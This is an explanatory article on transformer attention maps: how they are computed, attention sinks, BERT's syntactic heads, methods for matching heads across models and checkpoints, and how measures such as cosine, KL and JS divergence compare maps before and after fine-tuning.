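# Do attention-map findings persist across model sizes and fine-tuning?

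## What is an attention map, and what kind of finding is drawn from one?

An attention map is a square table of numbers that records how an attention head, one component of a language model, relates the pieces of a text to one another. Attention heads are part of the transformer, the neural network design that nearly all large language models now use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer for machine translation. The rows and columns of a map stand for readable words, so researchers inspect maps to work out what particular heads do. They have reported heads that link objects to verbs, heads that pick out the preceding word, and heads that seem to do very little. Most of these reports are based on one model at one point in its training, so it is uncertain whether the same heads would appear in a larger model or remain after further training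 of the same model.

### From a sentence to a map

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has several attention heads side by side, followed by a small network that treats each token separately, so only the heads move information between tokens. BERT-base, which Google released in 2018 and which was the subject of much of the early research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A sentence therefore produces 144 maps, one per head. The label 8-4 means layer 8, head 4.

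A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that token. To find the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, it takes the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key and divides it by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$. A function called softmax then makes all the scores in a row positive and makes them sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

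The weights $a_{ij}$ are the attention map. The head's output for token *i*, $o_i$, is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The layer then joins the outputs of its heads and mixes them with one more learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries and added the divisor because they suspected that, without it, long vectors would give very large products and push the softmax to extremes where training hardly progresses.

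Take the sentence "Mary reads old books", with one token per word and invented numbers. Suppose that the query of "books" gives scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 with the four keys, after the division. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48, and dividing each by that total gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The same arithmetic fills the other rows:

| | Mary | reads | old | books |
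|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mary** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **reads** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| **old** | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0 |
| **books** | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The zeros come from a mask that blocks attention to later tokens. Models that write text from left to right, such as the GPT and Llama families, use this mask, so the first token can attend only to itself and the only nonzero weight in its row is always 1.00. BERT has no such mask, so all sixteen cells of its map could hold a nonzero weight.

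A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little to the output. Suppose each value is a single number: 0.1 for "Mary", 2 for "reads", and 1 for each of the others. The output for "books" is then 0.064 + 0.48 + 0.09 + 0.03, or about 0.66. "Mary" receives 64% of the attention but supplies only about a tenth of the output. Similarly, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the first token's value vectors are much smaller than the average of the rest.

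### What the maps look like

If the small map above were drawn with dark cells for large weights, it would show a vertical stripe down its first column. Such a stripe marks an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention regardless of the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and traced the effect to softmax. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is available to every token after it. They also found that the position of the early tokens matters far more than their meaning. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B failed completely at predicting the text of a book (a perplexity of 5,158, where lower is better). Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered the perplexity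 to 5.40, and replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60.

Later experiments support this explanation. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained two GPT-2 models that were identical except that one had an extra 1 in the softmax denominator, which lets a row sum to less than 1. The first token received 4% of all attention in that model, compared with 46% in the other. When they lifted the mask for the first ten tokens of another model, a sink still formed, on the fifth token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with an input-dependent gate on the attention output have no sink. Sinks are very common in ordinary transformers, but a designer can remove them.

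The number of heads with a sink depends on how a sink is defined. Gu and colleagues count a head if the first token's average weight over all rows exceeds 0.3 (in the map above it is 0.76), but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose that threshold. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also require that the token carry little information. Their formula compares a column's total with the average column total, and they mention 1,000 times the average as a possible cut-off. Since every row sums to 1, the average column total is 1, so no column in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens could reach that cut-off.

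BERT's sinks are its separator tokens. Its input begins with a special start token and has a separator after each piece of text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separators, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. They speculated that a head attends to the separator when its own function does not apply. Their finding that small changes in the attention to separators hardly affected BERT's predictions from layer 5 upwards gives this some support.

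Diagonal lines appear when each token attends to a neighbour. Clark and colleagues counted four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next token, mostly in the lower layers. A model with a mask can have only previous-token heads. If the input is two sentences and tokens attend mainly within their own sentence, the map shows two square blocks along the diagonal. Many maps mix a stripe with a diagonal, and others change so much from text to text that they have no fixed shape. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) uses the same set of types to classify BERT's heads. Some heads in the lowest layers spread their weight so thinly that no word gets more than about a tenth, and their output is close to a plain average of the whole sentence.

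### What sets one checkpoint apart from another

Each attention map comes from a checkpoint, which is one saved set of weights. Two checkpoints with the same architecture can differ in size, seed, training step and tuning stage. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released a collection that varies the first three, with five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, ten seeds per size and 154 saved steps per run. The seed determines the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. In this collection it also changed the training sequences themselves, because the software shuffled the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences.

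Whether a pattern appears can depend on how long the model has been trained. In a small Llama-style model that Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, attention sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then strengthened. Someone who had only the weights from step 500 might have concluded that this design does not produce sinks.

The tuning stage records what happened after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. There are several kinds of further training:

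- Task tuning continues the training on one labelled task, such as marking the words that a negation covers, the task in Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*.
- Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers and is the usual first step from a text predictor to a chat model.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and makes those that earn a high reward more likely.
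- Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a cheaper way to carry out any of these: the original weight matrices stay frozen, and training adjusts only small matrices whose product the model adds to them.

Adapters can alter the attention maps too, since the head computes with the sum of the frozen and the added weights.

A current model may go through many such stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, divides the training before fine-tuning into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts, and the training that follows into supervised tuning, preference tuning (on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. "Before and after fine-tuning" can therefore refer to several pairs of checkpoints.

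The word "base" can refer to a model's size or to its training. Vaswani and colleagues called their two sizes "base" and "big", and BERT comes in base and large. Gu and colleagues instead use "base" for models that have not been fine-tuned, which they compare with "chat" models. A fine-tuned BERT-base is therefore a base model only in the first sense. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the second sense for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but identifies its Olmo 3 checkpoints more exactly, by stage and step (one is "stage1-step1413814"). "Pretrained model" is a safer term for a model before fine-tuning.

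### A finding from 2019

The study by Clark and colleagues, from the first year of research on BERT, shows how researchers draw a claim about language from a pattern in a map. They hypothesized that individual heads had learned particular grammatical relations, although BERT had trained on plain text without grammatical labels. Grammarians can describe a sentence as a set of links from each word to the word that governs it. In "Mary reads old books", "books" depends on "reads" as its direct object. If a head had learned this relation, the largest weight in the row for "books" should fall on "reads", or the largest weight in the row for "reads" should fall on "books".

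They ran BERT on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* in which linguists had already marked these links. BERT splits about 8% of the words into fragments, so they first converted the maps from tokens to words by adding up the weights going to a word's fragments and averaging the fragments' rows. Every row still summed to 1. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's guess, ignoring the start and separator tokens, and counted how often the guess matched the annotation. The procedure needs no training, so the matches can't come from a classifier on top of the model that learned the grammar by itself. For comparison, they scored a rule that always guesses the word at a fixed distance, and they reported the best distance for each relation.

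Head 8-10 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-distance rule, which always picks the word two places to the left. Head 8-11 linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the best such rule. The comparison matters because head 4-10 scored 70.4% on nouns that modify other nouns, but a fixed-distance rule scored 70.2%. No single head captured grammar as a whole. The best reached 34.5% over all relations, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word to the right.

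Clark and colleagues also found evidence that training, and not the architecture alone, had produced this. They trained a small classifier to recover the links from the attention of all 144 heads, combined with separate information about word meanings. It recovered 77% of them, compared with 30% when the maps came from a BERT whose weights were random apart from its word and position vectors. The researchers studied what the model had learned and did not address whether attention weights explain a model's outputs, a question others were already disputing.

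Clark and colleagues could drop BERT's sinks from the count because the sinks were special tokens. The same rule would give misleading scores in models where the sink is an ordinary word. In the invented map above, it would pick the sink, "Mary", as the governor of "books", although "reads" has the second-highest weight and the head might well track direct objects.

The grammatical results came from one checkpoint, the pretrained English BERT-base. Clark and colleagues also examined the "uncased" BERT, which ignores capital letters, but only for attention to special tokens. They found a similar pattern and took this as a sign of a systematic cause rather than an accident of training. They reported no such check for head 8-10. A year later, Zhao and Bethard objected that the study had considered only pretrained models and so could not show what happens to these heads after fine-tuning.

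*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an artifact, which is a particular set of weights, and the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the data and the training method. An experiment on one checkpoint supports conclusions about the artifact, but readers usually want to know about the procedure. The figure of 86.8% is equally compatible with a head that arose by luck in a single run, one that every BERT acquires whatever its seed or size, and one that any transformer develops after training on enough English.

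## When do two models have the same attention head?

To check whether BERT's direct-object head, 8-10, exists in a second model, we have to choose which of that model's heads to compare it with. A rule for making this choice is called a correspondence. If the second model is a fine-tuned copy of BERT, we can compare it with head 8-10 again. If the second model was trained separately or has a different size, its head 8-10 may share only its number with the original, and whether we find a match can depend on the rule we use.

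### Why head numbers survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model's weights, including each head's query, key and value matrices, and changes them in small steps that never exchange one head for another. Head 8-4 may behave differently after fine-tuning, but it is the same component, so researchers can directly compare its attention maps from before and after.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies this rule to Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version. The rule works here because the tuned model inherited its weights from the pretrained one. The paper justifies it by their shared architecture and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), which isn't quite enough, because two models from different seeds also share both. The ten early heads with the strongest effects on the tuned model's answers had an average effect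 of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the pretrained model. Choosing the ten by their strength after tuning probably exaggerates the gap, and the slope across the early heads was a more modest 1.33. The inputs also differed slightly, because the pretrained model has no chat template (the fixed markup around a user's request).

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that different heads may perform the same function at different points in a single pretraining run. A head's number therefore isn't enough to establish what the head does.

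Across separate runs the number identifies nothing. The output of an attention layer is a sum with one term per head:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} A_i\,X\,W_{V,i}\,W_{O,i}$$

Here $X$ holds the token vectors, $A_i$ is head *i*'s attention map, $W_{V,i}$ is its value matrix, and $W_{O,i}$ is the part of the layer's final mixing matrix that applies to that head. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that swapping all the matrices of two heads only reorders the terms, so the layer's output stays the same. A layer with 12 heads therefore has 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent numberings. Two BERTs trained from different seeds could contain an identical direct-object head, numbered 8-10 in one and 8-3 in the other.

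Layer numbers are more informative, because each layer works on the output of the one before. But they still don't transfer directly between model sizes. Layer 8 is two-thirds of the way up BERT-base, which has 12 layers, but a third of the way up BERT-large, which has 24.

Two models' head scores can correlate weakly just because their heads are numbered differently. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text and asked models to repeat it. They scored each head by the share of the sentence's tokens that received its largest attention weight as the model copied them. The scores of pretrained models and of variants trained further from them correlated above 0.8. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining recipes. But if the calculation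 pairs heads by number, as their charts by layer and head suggest, two families with the same heads in a different order could also show a correlation that low. Their finding that about 3% to 6% of heads score above 0.1 in every model doesn't depend on the numbering.

### Rules for pairing heads

One alternative to the layer number is relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 8 of 12 and layer 16 of 24 both have a relative depth of 0.67. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) projected the activity of heads from models with 2 to 12 layers into one space and found that heads of similar relative depth clustered together. But relative depth only narrows the search to a layer or a few neighbouring layers, and cannot pick out one of the 16 heads in a layer of BERT-large.

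To pick out a head, researchers usually compare what the heads do on the same texts. Suppose some measure gives the similarity of heads A and B in one model to heads 1 and 2 in another:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Head A** | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Head B** | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Best match assigns each head to the most similar head in the other model. Here it assigns both A and B to head 1, with a mean similarity of 0.875. One-to-one matching allows each head only one partner and selects the pairing with the highest mean similarity. That pairing is A with 2 and B with 1, which has a mean of 0.825, compared with 0.60 for A with 1 and B with 2. The same similarities therefore give head 1 as the counterpart of head A under best match, but head 2 under one-to-one matching.

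With two heads in each model, there are only two pairings to try. For larger sets, the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the best total without trying them all. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) uses it to align the heads of two transformers and reports that four of the five distance measures tested gave very similar results. A simpler procedure, which repeatedly takes the most similar pair still available, can do much worse. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) uses this procedure to match learned features rather than heads. On the table above, it would pair A with 1 first, leaving B with 2, and end at 0.60. A paper that reports "one-to-one matching" should therefore state which procedure it used.

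Before the transformer existed, Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared best-match and one-to-one matching in *Convergent Learning* (2015), using four image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Best match always gives an equal or higher total similarity, because it maximizes the same sum but lets several units share a partner. The two rules agreed for many units, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units to represent faces and the other only five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. A poor one-to-one match may therefore mean that the networks use different numbers of units for the same feature. They also found first-layer units whose best match in the other network correlated at only about 0.3. Best match always returns a partner, even when no real counterpart exists,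 so researchers have to report the similarity along with the pair.

Best match also depends on which model you start from. If you start from heads 1 and 2 in the table, both match head A, and the mean is 0.85 instead of 0.875. This matters when many heads in one model resemble each other, as heads with an attention sink do. If ten of a layer's 12 heads had a sink and the other model had a single sink head, all ten would match it well, though most of the other model's heads might have no good match. Bali and colleagues argue that best match makes the Hungarian algorithm unnecessary. It does handle the arbitrary numbering of heads, but a high average doesn't establish that two models have the same set of heads. Best match is better suited to checking whether another model has a head similar to a particular one, and it works for models of different sizes.

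Researchers can compare two models without pairing their heads by defining a role, scoring every head in both models on how well it fits that role, and comparing the scores. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) does this for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Each model receives a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row, and a head's score is its average attention to that following token during the repeat. The scoring is the same before and after fine-tuning, but the cut-off for counting a head as an induction head depends partly on where the curve of that model's ranked scores bends. A head with a score of 0.2 could therefore count in one checkpoint and not in the other.

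Different scores can also have the same name. Like Wu and colleagues, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) uses the term "retrieval heads", but it identifies them by their output rather than their attention. A head qualifies if, for at least 10% of the prompts of one style, the correct answer is among the ten tokens that its output promotes most. A head could therefore meet one definition but not the other.

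### Why more candidates give better matches

The best-match similarity is a maximum, so adding a candidate head can raise it but never lower it. If the second model in the example had a third head with a similarity of 0.88 to B, B's best match would rise from 0.85 to 0.88. A third head with a similarity of 0.50 would leave it at 0.85.

Searching more heads raises the best match score even when the heads are unrelated. If their similarities were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of two would average 0.67, the best of 12 0.92, and the best of 144 0.99. Real similarities are less random, and the effect can be small. When Bali and colleagues widened their search from the same layer to all layers, the scores rose only slightly, and they attribute the rise to the larger pool.

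Taking the highest similarity over all heads biases comparisons across sizes, because larger models have more heads. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analysed the same problem for layers and showed that when two models are unrelated, the expected maximum over $M$ comparisons can exceed the mean by up to an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. To correct for this, they shuffle one model's data so that its responses no longer correspond to the same inputs, take the maximum again, and repeat this many times. They count a similarity only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled maxima. After this correction, much of the previously reported convergence between larger models disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

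The shuffle test could reject genuine matches between attention heads. A head that always attends to the previous token produces nearly the same map for any text of a given length, so shuffling the texts would barely change the similarity between it and its partner. A simpler precaution is to choose the partner on one set of inputs and measure the similarity on another, as *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) does for individual units. This removes matches that arise by chance on particular texts, but a close match is still more likely in a larger model because it has more candidate heads.

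### Five ways for a finding to carry over

A finding can carry over to another model in one respect and fail in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers should specify the respect. A list of head numbers is an adequate result for someone who wants to describe one model, but it can't be the part that generalizes. He takes his approach from neurophysiology, where individual nervous systems also differ and researchers compare cells by their gene expression, function, timing and connections. For models he proposes five axes of correspondence:

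| Axis | What is compared | Sample claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the heads do, wherever they are | All the models have heads that perform function X |
| Developmental | When the heads appear in training | Heads performing X emerged after 2 billion tokens in all the models |
| Positional | The layer, in absolute or relative terms | Heads performing X are at a relative depth of 0.5 in all the models |
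| Relational | How the heads interact with other components | Heads performing X are in the layer directly after heads performing Y |
| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or activity | The weights of heads performing X always lie in the same region of weight space |

According to the studies Trott cites, induction heads generalize on four of the axes. They occur in models of many sizes, form at similar times, tend to have similar relative depths, and work together with a head that attends to the previous token. He suggests that they generalize because their function concerns sequences of tokens, which are what a model processes, and because it directly helps predict the next token. That function may also extend from exact repetitions to more abstract ones. By the first criterion, a head that tracks direct objects seems less likely to generalize, since the direct object is a category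 from human grammar.

### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the previous token, which he calls 1-back heads. They are simple and probably useful to any language model, so they should appear even in small ones. He used Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) from the PolyPythias collection, with nine seeds for each size. He examined each of these 36 training runs, which all used the same data, at 16 checkpoints. He ran the models on the sentences of ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

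For a sentence of $n$ tokens, head $h$'s score is its average attention from each token to the one before:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

In the invented map of "Mary reads old books", the relevant weights are 0.73, 0.09 and 0.09, so the score is 0.91/3, or about 0.30. Most of it comes from "reads", whose previous token, "Mary", is also the sink. In a sentence of 25 tokens, that weight would add at most 1/24, or about 0.04, to the score, so sinks distort the score much less in longer sentences.

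Trott took the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint and plotted its score over training. In all four sizes the score rose sharply at about step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single smooth curve that depended only on the logarithm of the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all sizes and seeds. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two different sizes. In the smallest model, the ten stories gave almost the same trajectories.

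High correlations are easier to get here than they may seem, because any two curves that stay flat and then jump at about the same step will correlate strongly, even if one jumps much higher. Only a few of the 16 checkpoints come after the first 1,000 steps, so the data show only roughly when the jump happens. The trajectory also follows the highest score, which may belong to different heads at different checkpoints. There is good evidence that some head in each run acquires the pattern in the same early period, but this evidence does not track any particular head over time.

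The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back heads appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across sizes, attention to the previous token showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was lower on average in later layers. When Trott instead scored heads by the ratio of attention to the previous token to attention to the token itself, the positional results changed but the developmental results did not. He concludes that 1-back heads appear at regular points in training but not in regular positions in the model.

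Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The peak rose by 0.07 for each unit of log parameters. If the logarithm is to base 10, as elsewhere in the paper, the largest model's peak would be about 0.10 higher than the smallest's. Part of this difference could come from the number of heads, which is 24 in the smallest model and 384 in the largest. With more heads, the highest score would tend to be larger even if the heads were no more specialized on average. Trott's regressions include the number of parameters but do not adjust for the number of heads, and the two grow together in these models.

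### Objections to looking for general findings

Trott points out that interpretability researchers have long looked for universal circuits, groups of components that perform the same task in many models. If circuits were universal, researchers could catalogue them once rather than having to study each important model from scratch. He accepts that generalizability would not matter to anyone who thinks interpretability should only describe individual models.

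Automated tools might make such a catalogue unnecessary by finding the circuits in every new model. Trott replies that the tools would produce many separate descriptions, and researchers would still need a theory to explain how and why models resemble each other. This gives scientists a reason to want the theory, but it is a weaker answer for someone who only needs to check one model before using it.

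In practice, most developers do not release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints. The models that exist are also not a representative sample of possible models, because commercial and research interests determine which ones people train. Trott grants both points and says they make the question harder but no less important. Pythia and OLMo 2 provide some of the necessary material, and a study of position alone does not need checkpoints from pretraining.

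Trott says he deliberately chose a very simple kind of head and closely related models, because if findings did not generalize even there, they would be unlikely to generalize for more complex mechanisms. That justifies the test, but success in the easiest case is weak evidence that findings will generalize for heads with more specialized roles or across models trained on different data.

Finally, Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match. A critic could therefore call the other axes superfluous, but Trott regards them as further evidence, and finds it informative if two circuits do the same thing but emerge at different times. However, his own case study does not compare the heads by function. He identified 1-back heads by their attention and states that he did not investigate their role in the models' predictions.

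## How is the difference between two attention maps measured?

After pairing a head in one model with a head in another, we can run both models on the same text and compare the two tables of attention weights. Researchers use several formulas for this, and two heads that look nearly identical under one can look very different under another. The result also depends on how researchers process the maps beforehand, such as by averaging over heads or leaving out the attention sink.

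### Five measures

Cosine similarity treats each map as one long list of weights. For maps $A$ and $B$ with weights $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$, it is

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}b_{ij}^2}}$$

The value is 1 for identical maps and 0 if no cell has weight in both. Large weights affect the value most because the formula multiplies the two maps' weights in each cell. A cell with a weight of 0.9 in both maps adds 0.81 to the numerator, while a cell with 0.05 in both adds 0.0025.

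Cosine similarity doesn't show the direction in which attention changed. Younes (2025), in *DeformAr*, a thesis on models that recognise names in Arabic and English text, used it to compare every head's attention before and after fine-tuning. For one sentence in each language, he looked at the head that had changed most. Its attention had moved onto the separator token in the Arabic model and away from the separator to other words in the English model, but both changes produced a low cosine similarity. The pattern of change across heads in these sentences also differed from the average over the whole test set, so a single sentence is a poor guide to the overall pattern.

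Some papers compute the cosine for each row and average the results. *EIT* (2022), which describes a modified transformer, does this to compare heads within a layer. The average can differ from the cosine of the flattened maps because flattening gives more influence to rows with concentrated weight. Suppose two maps have two rows each. In the first row, both maps put all their weight on the same token. In the second, each map splits its weight evenly between two tokens, and the two pairs don't overlap. The row-by-row average is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50, while the cosine of the flattened maps is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

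*IAM* (Zhao, Li and Zhao, 2025) compared similarity measures while trying to save computation. It replaced attention maps in the later half of Qwen2-72B's layers with the most similar maps from a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B. The large model's log perplexity rose from 2.136 to 2.577 when it chose the maps by cosine, to 2.589 with the sum of absolute differences, and to 4.976 with Pearson correlation. The Pearson result is odd, because Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each list's mean. In a long text the mean weight is close to zero, so the two measures should usually choose similar maps. The test also ranks measures by how well the large model keeps predicting text, which is not the same as how well they detect a change in a head's role.

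The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares one row at a time. It treats a row as a probability distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(a_i\,\|\,b_i)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,\ln\frac{a_{ij}}{b_{ij}}$$

The value is 0 for identical rows and has no upper limit. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. The first row is the reference, and its weights determine how much each token counts. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* uses the pretrained model as the reference and averages the values over rows and texts, then over heads.

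Swapping the reference map changes the KL divergence. If a pretrained head has the row (0.99, 0.01) and the fine-tuned head has (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.64 nats with the pretrained row as the reference and 1.61 nats with the fine-tuned row. KL is most sensitive to tokens that receive weight in the reference but almost none in the other map, so using the pretrained model as the reference emphasises attention that fine-tuning removed over attention it added.

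KL also doesn't show whether the tokens' ranking by attention weight has changed. Changing a row from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.51, 0.49) gives 0.18 nats and changing it to (0.49, 0.51) gives 0.20, although only the second change affects which token receives the most attention. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which compares models tuned on clean and corrupted data, therefore pairs KL with a rank measure. Ranking matters for findings like the direct-object head, which Clark and colleagues scored by the largest weight in each row.

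Two other measures remove the dependence on a reference. The symmetrised KL divergence, $S$, averages the two directions. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each row with the average of the two, $m_i$:

$$S(a_i,b_i)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(a_i\|b_i)+\mathrm{KL}(b_i\|a_i)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(a_i,b_i)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(a_i\|m_i)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(b_i\|m_i),\qquad m_i=\tfrac12(a_i+b_i)$$

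Each weight in either row is at most twice the corresponding weight in $m_i$, so no ratio inside the logarithm can exceed 2, and JS is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) applies this formula to attention rows and averages the results over words.

The last measure is the difference in a head score, $\Delta R_h = R_h(B)-R_h(A)$, where $R_h$ might be the average attention to the previous token. Its sign shows whether a head has moved towards a role or away from it. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) maps such differences head by head and reports that attention to matching words generally fell after fine-tuning, especially from layer 11 onwards. Its scores for attention to rare words had clear trends across layers but varied widely between heads in the same layer,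 which a layer average would hide.

A head score measures only one role, such as attending to the previous token, so it can lead to a different conclusion than a measure of the whole map. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a model with half as many layers that was trained to imitate it. When heads were paired by relative depth, their mean cosine similarity was 0.894, which suggests close agreement. But average attention to the previous token in layer 1 was about 0.24 in GPT-2 and 0.36 in DistilGPT-2. Part of that gap may come from depth, since layer 1 is proportionally further into the shallower model.

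| Measure | Identical maps | Most different | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | The largest weights |
| KL | 0 | No limit | Tokens with weight in the reference and almost none in the other map |
| Symmetrised KL | 0 | No limit | Tokens with weight in one map and almost none in the other |
| JS | 0 | 0.69 nats | Shifts of substantial weight |
| Head score difference | 0 | Depends on the score | Only the cells that belong to the role |

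### Two formulas under one name

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, compared Llama models of different sizes and tuning stages by what they call the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The formula they give is

$$D(A,B)=\tfrac12\sum_i\big[\mathrm{KL}(A_i\|B_i)+\mathrm{KL}(B_i\|A_i)\big]$$

This formula is the symmetrised KL divergence, summed over the rows of the map. It compares each pair of rows directly, without using their average, so it has no upper limit. For any two different rows, the symmetrised KL is at least four times the JS divergence. Summing over the rows instead of averaging also multiplies the result by the number of rows. For the study's sentences, which had about ten words, the formula would therefore give at least 40 times the average JS divergence per row.

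The paper found a larger effect of model size than of instruction tuning. The label doesn't undermine that finding, because every comparison used the same formula, but comparing the paper's values with JS divergences from another paper can mislead. A value above 0.69 nats for a single row is a warning sign, because a true JS divergence can't be that large.

Even correctly labelled values can be in different units. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (2019) chose Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence because it lies between 0 and 1, which is its range with base-2 logarithms. The same divergence is 1.44 times as large in those units (bits) as in nats, which use natural logarithms.

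### How a sink can hide a difference

According to Su and colleagues, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models. If two heads share a sink, much of their attention agrees before we have compared anything else. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, illustrate the problem with two short rows, in which the first token is the sink:

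$$p=(0.90,\;0.08,\;0.02)\qquad r=(0.90,\;0.02,\;0.08)$$

Apart from the sink, the heads have opposite preferences. The first gives the second token four times as much attention as the third, and the other head does the reverse. The sum of products in the cosine formula is 0.81 + 0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0.8132. The squared length of each row is 0.81 + 0.0064 + 0.0004 = 0.8168, so the cosine is 0.8132/0.8168, or 0.996. The sink contributes nothing to KL, because its two weights are equal:

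$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|r)=0.08\ln 4+0.02\ln\tfrac14=0.06\ln 4\approx 0.083$$

For JS divergence, the average row is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Each row's KL divergence from this average is 0.08 ln 1.6 + 0.02 ln 0.4, or about 0.019. The JS divergence is the mean of these two equal values, so it is also about 0.019.

Now we remove the sink and renormalise by dividing the remaining weights by their sum, 0.10. The rows become (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The cosine is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. KL is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼, or 0.83 nats. The average row is (0.5, 0.5), so JS is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or 0.19 nats.

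| | With the sink | Without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.996 | 0.47 |
| KL (nats) | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| Symmetrised KL (nats) | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| JS (nats) | 0.019 | 0.19 |

Removing the sink raises both KL and JS exactly tenfold. When two rows give the sink the same weight $s$, each divergence equals $(1-s)$ times the divergence between the remaining weights, renormalized, and here $1-s$ is 0.1. The effects of the choice of formula and the treatment of the sink can also compound. For these two rows, one paper could report a JS divergence of 0.019 with the sink, while another using Gao and colleagues' formula without the sink would report 0.83.

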